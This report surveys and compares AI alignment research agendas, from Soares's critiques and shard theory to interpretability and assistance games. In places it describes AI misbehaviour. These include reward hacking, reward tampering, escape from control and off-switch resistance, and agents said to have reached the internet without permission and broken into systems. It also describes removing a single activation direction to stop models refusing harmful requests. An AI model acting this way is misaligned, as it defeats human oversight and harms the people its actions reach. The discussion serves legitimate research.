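In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) asks whether each of about a dozen lines of work would help with a sharp left turn. Most entries are short imagined conversations with a researcher. Soares responds to a proposal for training AI to be truthful by saying that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI reliably maximise even the amount of diamond in the universe. Truth is much harder to define than diamond, which is only carbon atoms in a lattice.

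Soares also criticized eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), an Alignment Research Center project that aimed to train a "reporter" to reveal what a model knows, including whether the model was planning something harmful. He objected that the reporter would no longer be able to follow the model's thinking once the model invented new concepts, just as a tool for decoding an ape's vision would be little help with a human's thoughts about topology.

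Soares was kinder to John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, which explores whether very different minds end up with the same basic concepts. He doubted that they do, but thought that the work would solve a large part of the alignment problem if it succeeded. He also supported interpretability research, but doubted that it would progress far enough.

Soares's main complaint in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* was that the alignment problem was neglected. He described it as normally hard and predicted "death by problem not assailed". He would start to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent agendas as promising as Wentworth's. So he was asking for new agendas as well as criticising old ones.

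But he gave newcomers little to start on. One reader of the sharp left turn post asked what to read to find out whether they could make progress. The reply suggested an introductory field guide and a 2019 paper on how trained models acquire goals, and expressed more confidence in "methodology and problem statements" than in existing attempts at solutions. This was honest, but it didn't give the reader a problem they could work on.

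### Christiano and Wentworth on concreteness

Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center, replied to Soares in the comments. He recommended trying to solve the hardest difficulty that one can describe concretely, even if others are bound to turn up. His team wrote down specific ways a model might become capable beyond its training, such as learning an accurate causal model of the world or continuing to learn after release. Then they checked whether a proposed alignment method would keep up (see "Building criticism into the research itself"). They could not do this with Soares's "capabilities well", his image for the pull towards competence. Christiano wanted to know what the AI would be computing, and why a reporter that could follow the computation before the turn would be unable to follow it afterwards.

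Wentworth objected that Christiano was assuming that stating the problem faithfully isn't the hard part. If it is the hard part, people who work only on problems they can already state will fail automatically. Researchers often notice similar trouble in many plans before they can say exactly what it is. Wentworth thought they should then look for a definition that covers all those cases, and mostly ignore plans that don't address the trouble. He compared Christiano's position to having no opinion on an updated covid vaccine until the final clinical trial is finished.

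Christiano answered that "concrete" didn't have to mean "formal". A critic can give examples, say where in a particular plan the trouble would appear, and be willing to change their mind if it doesn't. He accepted generalising from repeated failures, but denied that the sharp left turn was based on any. He said that existing plans failed in much simpler ways, and that nobody had produced a plan that avoided those failures but failed because of a sharp left turn. As an analogy, he imagined a cryptographer who wants to stop eavesdroppers from impersonating each party to the other, and a sceptic who objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard.

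Another participant worried that Wentworth's approach could keep someone searching indefinitely for a precise version of a problem that doesn't exist. Wentworth thought that trying to define the problem would show whether it existed.

Wentworth may well be right that some important problems are hard to state. But a critic who can't state the problem will mostly persuade people who already share the intuition, and even they won't know what to work on. Kuhn's astrologers had the same difficulty, because their failures gave nobody anything to work on. Christiano's standard is therefore better for getting an agenda adopted, even if it sometimes leads researchers away from the most important problem.

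Wentworth, one of the people whose work Soares had reviewed, came close to meeting it himself. When someone asked what interpretability research aimed at the sharp left turn would involve, he gave three requirements for the tools: they should keep working when the type of model changes, reliably link structures inside the model to things that people understand, and rule out dangerous reasoning that bypasses those structures. A researcher could plan a project around any of these.

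### Imagined opponents

Another reader said they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases, because a critic who can't produce a quotation may be arguing with a stereotype. Soares had admitted the problem in the post. He had shown a few dialogues to the people in them, but didn't do this for most of the others because it delayed publication.

Researchers whose work Soares had described corrected him in the comments. Someone from the ELK project said that the team didn't expect to be able to ask an AI whether it was being deceptive, because the AI might not know. Wentworth said that he didn't spend most of his time on the topic that Soares's imaginary version of him described. A researcher who co-wrote the paper on truthful AI said that the team had never offered truthfulness as a complete plan. Richard Ngo, whom Soares had portrayed as seeing no reason to worry, put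 roughly a 20% chance on Soares's view being right.

Quotations didn't entirely prevent misreadings. Soares quoted real emails and posts about Stuart Armstrong's work on extending an AI's goals to new situations, and summarised part of it as getting image classifiers to ask for labels on ambiguous data. Armstrong replied that this was a minor part of the method and that he had repeatedly tried to play it down. Soares might have caught the problem by sending him a draft first.

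The dialogues did narrow the disagreement from whether alignment is hard in general to how likely a sharp left turn is. Rohin Shah of DeepMind agreed that his plans didn't do much about a sharp left turn, and said this was because he thought one unlikely.

Others praised Soares for engaging seriously with so many people's research, which one commenter called rare in the field. The same commenter valued the post partly for questioning technical alignment research, which they suspected might not be worth doing at all. Praise for that reason should slightly worry a proposer who wants colleagues.

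### What MIRI did next

MIRI changed its own work more than it changed anyone else's. In 2023 it decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described that work as its new top priority. MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to listen.

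Not everyone agreed. Lisa Thiergart, who worked on research at MIRI, wrote in a footnote to the strategy update that research was its greater strength in the longer run. A reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, which is weak evidence that it can't be done. A commenter on MIRI (2024), a June newsletter, wrote that former members working on the theory of agents still had no institutional home and had raised little money.

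By the end of 2025, MIRI had about seven people on communications, a separate governance team, and "a small amount" of in-house alignment research (MIRI, 2025). Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list that September, and the governance team had helped draft a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI hoped to raise $6 million that winter and raised $3.4 million. Then Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a channel for AI news and analysis.

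The criticism was poor at recruiting alignment researchers but fairly effective at raising money and public attention for a different project. One reason may be that a researcher who acts on "stop building this" needs something else to work on, while a government does not.

It remains unclear whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the sharp left turn. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet without permission in spring 2026 and were breaking into other companies' systems by July. These incidents are alarming, and they count against the view that ordinary training had solved the alignment problem. But investigators could study them afterwards, which fits Christiano's expectation of smaller failures along the way at least as well as it fits a single sudden break.

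### Shard theory and activation steering

Alex Turner published *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* in July 2022, the same month as Soares's tour. In September, Pope and Turner followed it with *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. The first essay is mostly criticism and the second is mostly a theory, so the agenda opened with criticism only if the July essay counts as its start.

Turner challenged a common assumption about reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good actions and adjusts it to make them more likely. Many alignment researchers thought that a capable model trained this way would want reward and might seize control of whatever dispenses it. Turner argued that this doesn't follow, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot rewarded for binning litter may just learn to pick litter up when it sees some, without ever representing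 the reward. A model could still come to seek reward, but predicting that it will requires a further argument.

Shard theory applies the same idea to human values. A baby who tastes juice and finds it rewarding becomes more likely to reach for juice when some is nearby. Pope and Turner call the resulting bundle of tendencies a shard. On their account, a person's values are many such shards, which become active in different situations and bargain with one another.

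In December 2022 Turner used this picture to criticize a standard way of dividing up the alignment problem. "Outer alignment" means writing a training objective that captures what people want, and "inner alignment" means getting the model to adopt that objective. Turner thought this division turned one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. If the objective is only a tool for shaping the model, it doesn't have to describe human values perfectly, and the model doesn't have to pursue it. Parents can use praise to raise an honest child without having an exact definition of honesty or wanting praise to become the child's goal.

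Turner also took up Soares's diamond challenge. In October 2022 he sketched how a designer might reward an AI early in training for approaching diamonds. The idea was that the AI would come to value diamonds before it was clever enough to game the training process, then protect that value as it grew more capable. Soares replied in detail, doubting that the value would survive once the AI reflected on its own goals. The exchange was better than most of the imagined ones because both sides had a specific proposal to discuss.

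Turner's group ran the experiments in 2023 on a small network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner's group found eleven channels in the middle of the network that tracked where the cheese was. By editing the activity in those channels, they could often draw the mouse towards a place they chose.

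The researchers also recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, then subtracted the difference from its activity while the mouse was moving. The mouse then largely ignored the cheese. This fits the idea that the network has several goals that depend on the situation, but it only weakly supports shard theory as an account of human values, since many other theories are also consistent with a network learning two habits.

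In May 2023 the group tried the same trick on GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. If *h* is the model's internal activity at some layer while it reads a prompt, the method replaces it with

*h* + *c*(*h*₁ − *h*₂),

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the activity for two contrasting prompts and *c* sets the strength. With "Love" and "Hate" as the contrasting prompts, the model continued "I hate you because" in a much more affectionate way. The method, now usually called activation steering, needs no further training. Anyone with an openly released model and a few lines of code could try it on another pair of words that afternoon.

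Many people went on to use activation steering. Later in 2023, Nina Panickssery and colleagues, including Turner, averaged the difference in activations over many pairs of contrasting examples and used it to steer Llama 2. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests in thirteen open models. Researchers at Anthropic used similar directions in 2025 to monitor and adjust traits such as flattery.

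Arb Research's 2025 survey has a separate entry for steering, which lists neither Turner nor Pope. But the entry is broad enough that its four papers include a method that edits a model's weights and a defence against malicious prompts, so its existence doesn't show how many people use the 2023 technique.

Turner's group doesn't deserve all the credit for steering either. Nishant Subramani and colleagues had extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022, and at least two other teams published related methods within months of the GPT-2 result. Steering would almost certainly have caught on without shard theory, though perhaps a little later.

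But on AxBench, a benchmark from early 2025, prompting controlled a model's behaviour better than any of the steering methods tested. Turner's own team at Google DeepMind reported that trained steering vectors made an early version of Gemini 1.5 more truthful but didn't beat better prompts on the next version, so the team ended the project. Even so, steering drew more outside interest than the theory did, since outsiders cared enough to build a benchmark for it.

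The method has spread further than shard theory. Most papers on steering don't need the theory's vocabulary or its account of where values come from. But the theory may have helped Turner's group find the method, in which case the critique was useful mainly to the people who wrote it. People who expect a network to contain several competing goals have a reason to look for the part that tracks cheese and try switching it off.

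### Beyond preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, appeared in August 2024 and later in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. Its target is the idea that aligning an AI means satisfying human preferences. Companies commonly train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer, fitting a model to those choices, and training the chatbot to score well on it. The paper challenges four assumptions behind this approach:

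- People act so as to satisfy their preferences as well as they can.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, a single number that sums up how good an outcome is.
- Aligning AI with one person means matching that person's preferences.
- Aligning AI with many people means combining their preferences.

Some values don't fit on a single scale. Suppose someone can't choose between teaching in their home town (A) and nursing abroad (B). Call the teaching job with an extra $100 a year A+. They prefer A+ to A, but they still can't choose between A+ and B. If every job had a utility *u*, being unable to choose would mean that *u*(A) = *u*(B). Then *u*(A+) > *u*(A) = *u*(B), and they should choose A+ over B. Since they don't, no such utility describes this person, and an AI that infers one from their choices will be wrong about them.

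A defender could fairly answer that a rough utility is good enough for a chatbot choosing between two recipes. That answer is less convincing for an AI that acts on someone's behalf for weeks, because small errors about what that person values could add up.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. A doctor's duties, for example, go beyond giving patients whatever they prefer. The paper follows its critique with this proposal, and it suggests alternatives to each of the four assumptions. Philosophers could start working on these alternatives immediately, but experimenters had more to do because the paper came without a dataset, code or a test that a role-based assistant should pass.

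Much of the follow-up has involved the original team. In 2025 Sydney Levine, Franklin, Zhi-Xuan and others proposed that AI systems approximate the agreements people would reach if they had time to negotiate. Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Ryan Lowe and colleagues published a related programme on richer models of value, covering institutions as well as AI. The agenda also gained people, since both papers included researchers who hadn't worked on the first one.

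The paper's influence on companies is hard to judge. AI developers now write long documents about how their assistants should behave, which looks like what the paper proposed. But Anthropic was already training models on written principles in 2022, and OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, three months before the paper. A company could also adopt the idea with almost no visible change, by asking raters which answer better meets the standards for an assistant instead of which one they prefer, and leaving the rest of the training alone.

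### Scientist AI and LawZero

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in February 2025, argues against the leading companies' plan to build general-purpose agents, systems that pursue goals in the world with little supervision. Training by reward can teach an agent to tamper with the reward, and training on human text can teach it human habits such as deception and self-preservation. A very capable agent with either fault could escape human control. The paper also describes an alternative at length, so it only barely counts as critique-first.

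The alternative, Scientist AI, would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that might account for the available data, and another would answer questions using all of those theories, weighted by how probable they are. Developers could use it for research, or as a guardrail that checks another AI's actions before they happen. The guardrail would estimate the probability of harm as

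P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

Suppose there are two theories about a new chemical process. One has a probability of 0.9 and gives a 0.1% chance of an explosion. The other has a probability of 0.1 and gives a 50% chance. The overall chance of an explosion is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509, or about 5%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the process, whereas a system that used only the more probable theory would allow it.

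The sum is easy to compute with two theories, but real questions have far too many to list, so Scientist AI would need a neural network to approximate the answer. The approximation might be worst for the unusual theories that matter most. An old economic objection to AI that only answers questions is that customers want work done, so companies that sell agents will tend to win. The guardrail partly addresses this, since companies could keep their agents and add a check, but only if they accept the delay and the blocked actions.

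This opening gave outsiders a definite proposal, parts of which researchers in probabilistic machine learning could tackle, but it didn't give them a working Scientist AI. Most of the people building one are at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. The agenda therefore has money and staff, but work by its own staff doesn't show that outsiders have adopted it.

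Bengio's reputation could explain most of this success. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and chairs the International AI Safety Report, so donors may have been backing him as much as the argument. A rough comparison is Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal to meet the demand for advanced AI with many limited services instead of a single general agent. Alignment researchers discussed his report widely, and Soares included the idea in his tour, but it never had a laboratory on the scale of LawZero. Bengio also had better timing, since by 2025 companies were selling agents and the danger was easier to imagine. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of Bengio's reputation, but it suggests that an unknown researcher would be unlikely to raise $30 million with a similar paper.

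### Comparing the four

None of these four critiques seems to have stopped the work it attacked, which is roughly what one would expect from the citation studies. Companies still train models with rewards and human comparisons, and they have put far more effort into agents since Bengio's paper than before it.

The best-funded agendas did not attract the most outside users. MIRI's donations from the winter of 2025–26 add up to about $16 million, and LawZero began with roughly twice that. Activation steering came from a handful of people working with small models, but it has probably had more outside users than the other three agendas combined. People could use it with almost no help from its founders and without agreeing with them. Someone who wanted to help with Scientist AI would have needed a good deal of machine-learning expertise and possibly a job in Montreal.

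The critics also needed different people to act. MIRI eventually appealed to governments and voters, and Bengio needed donors before he could hire anyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues were writing partly for philosophers, who can build their next paper on a good objection. Opening with criticism makes more sense for those audiences than for a research fellow with three months and little computing power.

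Turner's essays may have attracted some of the first readers of the 2023 experiments and some of the people who ran them. But someone who first heard of activation steering from the GPT-2 demonstration could use it without reading the argument about reward.

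## How alignment agendas that opened with constructive work fared

Four other agendas opened with problems, findings or a mathematical model. Their proposers worked at Google, OpenAI, a well-funded institute and one of the world's strongest AI departments, so they had as many advantages as the critics. The agendas differed much more in how easily outside researchers could contribute.

### MIRI's formal problems

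MIRI published its first technical agenda in December 2014, years before the essays that made it known for criticism. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted a theory of how a very capable AI should reason before anybody built such an AI. They compared the problem to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a position doesn't dictate the next move the way one step of a calculation dictates the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that follows every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, then works backwards. No computer can do that for a whole game, but programmers who understand the ideal can look for approximations that need less computation and explain why they should work.

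Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered specifically for alignment, and that would be risky to leave to an AI. They left out program verification, for example, because it already had an active research community. Leaving out such problems avoids duplicated effort, but it also steers an agenda away from people who already have the right training.

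One of the problems starts from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 account of an ideal predictor. The predictor considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, and rules out those that contradict its observations. It is outside the world it predicts, whereas a real AI runs on a computer within the world, which someone could unplug. Soares and Fallenstein asked which possible worlds such an AI should consider and how it should weigh them. They pointed out gaps in existing theories, including Solomonoff's, but most of the document sets out problems, so the agenda counts as construction-first.

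A mathematician could begin work on MIRI's agenda with pencil and paper. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers. The full packet, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, adds an annotated bibliography and offers the open problems as a guide for new researchers.

The best-known result concerned logical uncertainty, which is how confident to be in a mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much, because it assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) described a market in which imaginary traders buy and sell shares in claims. A share pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true, and its price serves as the claim's probability. By the paper's definition, the prices are good enough if no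 trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose the market prices each of a long series of claims at $0.30, but only one in ten turns out to be true. A trader who keeps selling these shares collects $0.30 on each and pays out $0.10 on average, a profit of about $200 over a thousand shares. If the price never moved, the trader's profits would grow without limit, and the trader could limit the risk by waiting for old shares to pay out before selling more. The definition rules this out, so the price must move towards $0.10, even while nobody can prove which of the claims are true. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes the algorithm for setting such prices as computable but inefficient. The result showed that this kind of reasoning is possible, but it gave engineers nothing practical to run.

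MIRI's logical induction paper got attention quickly. The institute's newsletter that October (MIRI 2016) reported discussions on two well-read blogs, Scott Aaronson's *Shtetl-Optimized* and the *n-Category Café*. But the follow-up posts in the newsletter had appeared on a forum devoted to MIRI's own line of research. Some outside researchers built on the paper later. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, with MIRI's Abram Demski, adapted its trading idea into a theory of how an agent with limited computing power should make decisions.

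Outsiders also assessed the agenda unusually carefully. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked several computer science professors and its own technical advisers to review papers from the agenda, and published some of their opinions in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Some reviewers found individual results new and impressive, but the foundation tentatively concluded that the research would do little to reduce the danger from AI compared with other technical work.

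A grant-maker there explained the doubts in 2017, after the foundation had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write a detailed case for the research. The grant-maker knew of nobody who had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to design or fix a working AI system. Few AI researchers had become advocates of the research, and training AI to reason from human examples and feedback seemed more promising to the grant-maker, who put the chance that MIRI's approach would be very helpful at about 10%.

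Having few advocates is weak evidence against an agenda, as the same grant-maker recognised. MIRI's work on decision theory seemed to be good philosophy, yet few philosophers had championed it. This may be partly because MIRI was outside the university system and its researchers wrote in an unfamiliar style. But that can't be the whole explanation, because academics at Berkeley did start publishing on how to specify human values and how to build an AI that lets people correct it, which were also in MIRI's 2014 agenda. Those topics were probably easier to connect to systems that AI researchers already knew how to build.

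The logical induction paper may have helped MIRI more with funders than with researchers. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed the paper very favourably.

By then MIRI had shifted much of its effort to new research that it kept private by default, so outsiders could not have taken it up. Soares later said that this private research had "largely failed", although some readers thought he meant the 2014 agenda. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he said that the cause might have been poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. MIRI was still publishing work in the spirit of the 2014 problems, such as Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one.

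Lack of money doesn't explain the limited uptake. MIRI expected to spend just over $7.4 million in 2020 and received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

### Five problems for machine-learning researchers

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were writing for people who already trained neural networks. The six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They explained their five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

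- *Side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer.
- *Reward hacking*: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight*: nobody has time to check every decision, so the robot has to learn from a few checks that it can throw out a stray sweet wrapper but not a stray phone.
- *Safe exploration*: the robot tries out mopping techniques and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
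- *Distributional shift*: the robot learned to clean in a factory and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

Each problem came with an experiment that a graduate student could run. For scalable oversight, the student could train a program to balance a simulated pole on a cart while revealing the reward on only a random 10% of attempts. The student would then check whether the program learned nearly as fast as usual. If that worked, the next steps were Atari games and then tasks where a person supplied the rewards.

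For side effects, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a simulated room full of vases and a penalty for disturbing things. The simplest penalty is λ × d(s, s₀), where d measures how much the room now differs from how it started and λ sets the strength. But this gives the robot a reason to undo every change, including a colleague moving a chair. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The robot is then not penalized for the moved chair, since the colleague would have moved it anyway. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The paper gave readers two flawed penalties and a simulated room where they could easily test a third.

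*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* tied its agenda to ordinary machine learning. It reviewed existing research on safe exploration and distributional shift, so specialists could see where their own work fitted in. It also described benefits for people with no particular interest in safety, such as learning from fewer rewards and speech recognisers that could tell when they were probably wrong. It avoided relying on superintelligence, on the grounds that this led to speculative discussions. It criticised other alignment work very mildly, noting near the end that MIRI had studied some of the same issues more philosophically and without much application to modern systems.

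Other researchers soon took up the problems. In 2017 a DeepMind team released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of eight simple game-like environments, several of which tested problems from the list. Victoria Krakovna and Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, developed better penalties for side effects. This work counts as outside uptake, although Amodei and colleagues had thanked Krakovna and two other members of the gridworlds team for detailed feedback on the original paper.

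Scalable oversight led to the biggest practical change. The paper suggested training a model to predict the reward, so that people would have to supply it less often. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind used this idea to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People compared about 900 pairs of short video clips and said which looked better. A second network learned to predict their choices and rewarded the robot accordingly. Companies later trained chatbots, including ChatGPT, in much the same way. The 2016 paper was only partly responsible, because Christiano had already written about similar ideas and other researchers had worked on learning from human feedback. Companies also had a strong commercial reason to adopt the method, whatever they thought of the safety argument.

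The most direct criticism came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), which compared three of the five problems with real cases. For scalable oversight, it looked at an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, on which a Texas hospital had spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised their guidelines for treating lung cancer. Four cases were too few to change the system's recommendations. The hospital ended the project before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

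Raji and Dobbe concluded that real failures depend on management, law and who has power over whom, as well as on what a designer tells the system to do. They wanted researchers to derive safety problems from case studies instead of starting with theory. This criticism is fair to the five problems as a guide to accidents with the AI of the 2010s, but weaker against them as research problems, because even a perfectly managed hospital would need a way to train a system whose advice doctors can't check often.

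Raji and Dobbe organised their paper under three of the original headings, so their paper also counts towards the agenda's uptake as this report defines it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites both their paper and the original, whereas most of the articles in the citation studies cited the original but not its critics.

Of the five problems, researchers still often discuss reward hacking and scalable oversight, and Arb Research lists several 2025 papers on each. Interest in penalties for side effects seems to have faded, perhaps because it is hard to say what counts as leaving things undisturbed when a language model answers a question.

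### Mechanistic interpretability up to 2024

Chris Olah, who co-led *Concrete Problems*, also started the agenda that attracted the most newcomers. In *Zoom In*, published in the online journal *Distill* in March 2020, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described what they found by examining an image classifier one neuron at a time. Some neurons responded to curves at a particular angle. Another responded to cars, and its connections to earlier neurons showed that it detected them by windows towards the top and wheels towards the bottom. The team called a group of neurons connected in this way a circuit.

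"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" made three claims, which it labelled speculative: networks contain features that people can understand, the connections between features form circuits that people can also understand, and different networks learn similar features and circuits. It acknowledged that some neurons didn't fit these claims, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also described interpretability as a field without a paradigm, in Kuhn's sense. Most of the article presented findings, so it counts as opening with constructive work.

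OpenAI soon put pictures of what activated the neurons in several vision models on a website where anyone could look for more circuits. Olah then co-founded Anthropic, and the group there turned to language models. One of its early findings was the induction head, a component that continues repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the induction head locates the earlier "Ada" and makes the word that followed it, "Lovelace", more likely to come next.

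Neel Nanda, who had worked in that group, did a lot to open the agenda to outsiders. In 2022 Nanda released the software library now called TransformerLens, which let people read and change a small language model's internal activity in a few lines of code. At the end of that year Nanda published a list of 200 open problems, with difficulty ratings and advice on getting started. The ARENA course taught the methods through programming exercises, and Nanda and others supervised newcomers in the MATS fellowship.

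In early 2023 Nanda and colleagues also gave newcomers an example of a nearly complete explanation. They studied a tiny network trained to add numbers on an imaginary clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. The network had learned to treat each number as an angle. For inputs *a* and *b*, it computed cosines and sines of *wa* and *wb*, where *w* is a whole-number multiple of 2π/113, and combined them using a formula from school trigonometry:

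cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

It then scored each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. The network used several values of *w* at once, which made the right answer stand out more clearly from its neighbours. The network failed when the researchers removed the activity that matched this explanation, but still worked when they removed the rest. A student could reproduce the work on one graphics chip.

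Neurons that responded to unrelated things were still a problem. In 2023 two teams, one at Anthropic and one outside it, showed that sparse autoencoders could separate a language model's mixed activity into cleaner features. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. That summer Google DeepMind released hundreds of sparse autoencoders, so people could study them without paying to train their own.

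Interpretability had many researchers by the end of 2024, though nobody seems to have counted them in 2020. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that more than 100 full-time equivalents worked on general interpretability and 10 to 50 on sparse autoencoders. A year later, Arb Research's survey put the sparse autoencoder figure at 50 to 100 and listed 44 outputs. Both surveys listed the funders of sparse autoencoder research as roughly everyone.

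Some critics thought people were joining interpretability research because it was easy to start, and that nobody had shown it was useful. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, complained in 2023 that researchers mostly explained toy networks or hand-picked behaviours and seldom checked whether their tools beat simpler ones at a practical task. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued the same year that interpretability was taking up too much of the alignment community's effort, because the case that it would prevent a catastrophe was weak.

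Software, exercises, a list of problems and mentors were probably what attracted people to interpretability. A newcomer in 2023 could find all of these, but hardly any examples of interpretability making a deployed model safer. The clock network is a lovely result, but it performs addition, a task that doesn't require a neural network.

It is harder to say whether too many people joined. Olah and colleagues had compared their work to early microscopy, and biologists had good reason to look at cells long before they knew which discoveries would help doctors. People can also learn skills on small models that they can later use on larger ones. These are good reasons to have a good number of people explore. But researchers still should have made more comparisons with simple methods, since these often took few resources. When Google DeepMind's team published such a comparison for sparse autoencoders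 in 2025, the results were poor enough that the team moved on to other work (see "Building criticism into the research itself").

### Assistance games and the "standard model"

In June 2016, the same month as *Concrete Problems*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell at Berkeley published a model that researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot has to learn this by watching the person, so the person has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot.

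Russell later gave a simple example. Harriet values a paper clip at θ dollars and a staple at 1 − θ dollars. Her robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. Harriet makes two paper clips, two staples or one of each, and then the robot makes 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52 and Harriet works alone, she should make two paper clips, worth $1.04, because one of each is worth only $1. But the robot would take two paper clips as a sign that she strongly prefers them, and would make 90 more. The totals are then:

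- two paper clips: 2θ + 90θ = 92 × 0.52 = $47.84
- one of each: $1 + $50 = $51

Harriet does better to make one of each, which shows the robot that she likes both about equally. She should make two paper clips only if 92θ is more than 51, or θ is above about 0.554. Earlier methods for learning goals from behaviour usually assumed that people act as though nobody were learning from them, so they would have inferred the wrong preferences from her choice.

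Later in 2016 the group used a similar model to explain why a robot might let someone switch it off. Suppose the robot has a plan with a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −15. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average. If the robot waits, and the owner knows whether the plan is good and switches the robot off if it isn't, the average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. A robot that cares about the owner's reward should therefore wait.

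Both papers gave students of robotics and reinforcement learning something to extend. For example, they could ask what happens when the person makes mistakes or when a robot has to serve several people. Amodei and colleagues cited both ideas that summer as a possible way to avoid side effects, although they thought practical systems were a long way off.

Ryan Carey, in work with MIRI, soon showed that the off-switch result could fail if the designer gave the robot the wrong beliefs. If the robot is certain that its plan is good, it gains nothing by waiting for the owner, and it loses something if the owner might press the switch by mistake. Others at MIRI argued that even a well-designed robot would stop deferring once it had learned everything it could from its owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied owners who make mistakes, and found that the robot would defer only if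 it was uncertain enough to outweigh those mistakes. Russell proposed giving robots very broad initial beliefs, so that they never wrongly rule out what people want. Nobody knows how to guarantee this in a large neural network.

Russell published his broader critique in *Human Compatible* (2019), three years after the first paper. He objected to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. People nearly always leave something out of an objective, and a more capable machine will do more damage in pursuing what they wrote down. Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. The first paper had already provided a mathematical model of this approach.

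Russell had been warning about badly specified objectives since at least 2014, so the constructive work didn't come first as clearly as the dates suggest. Still, the agenda's first technical paper was mostly a model and some results. The critique also reached far more people than the model. Russell and Peter Norvig put a version of it in the first chapter of the 2020 edition of their textbook, which universities worldwide use to teach AI.

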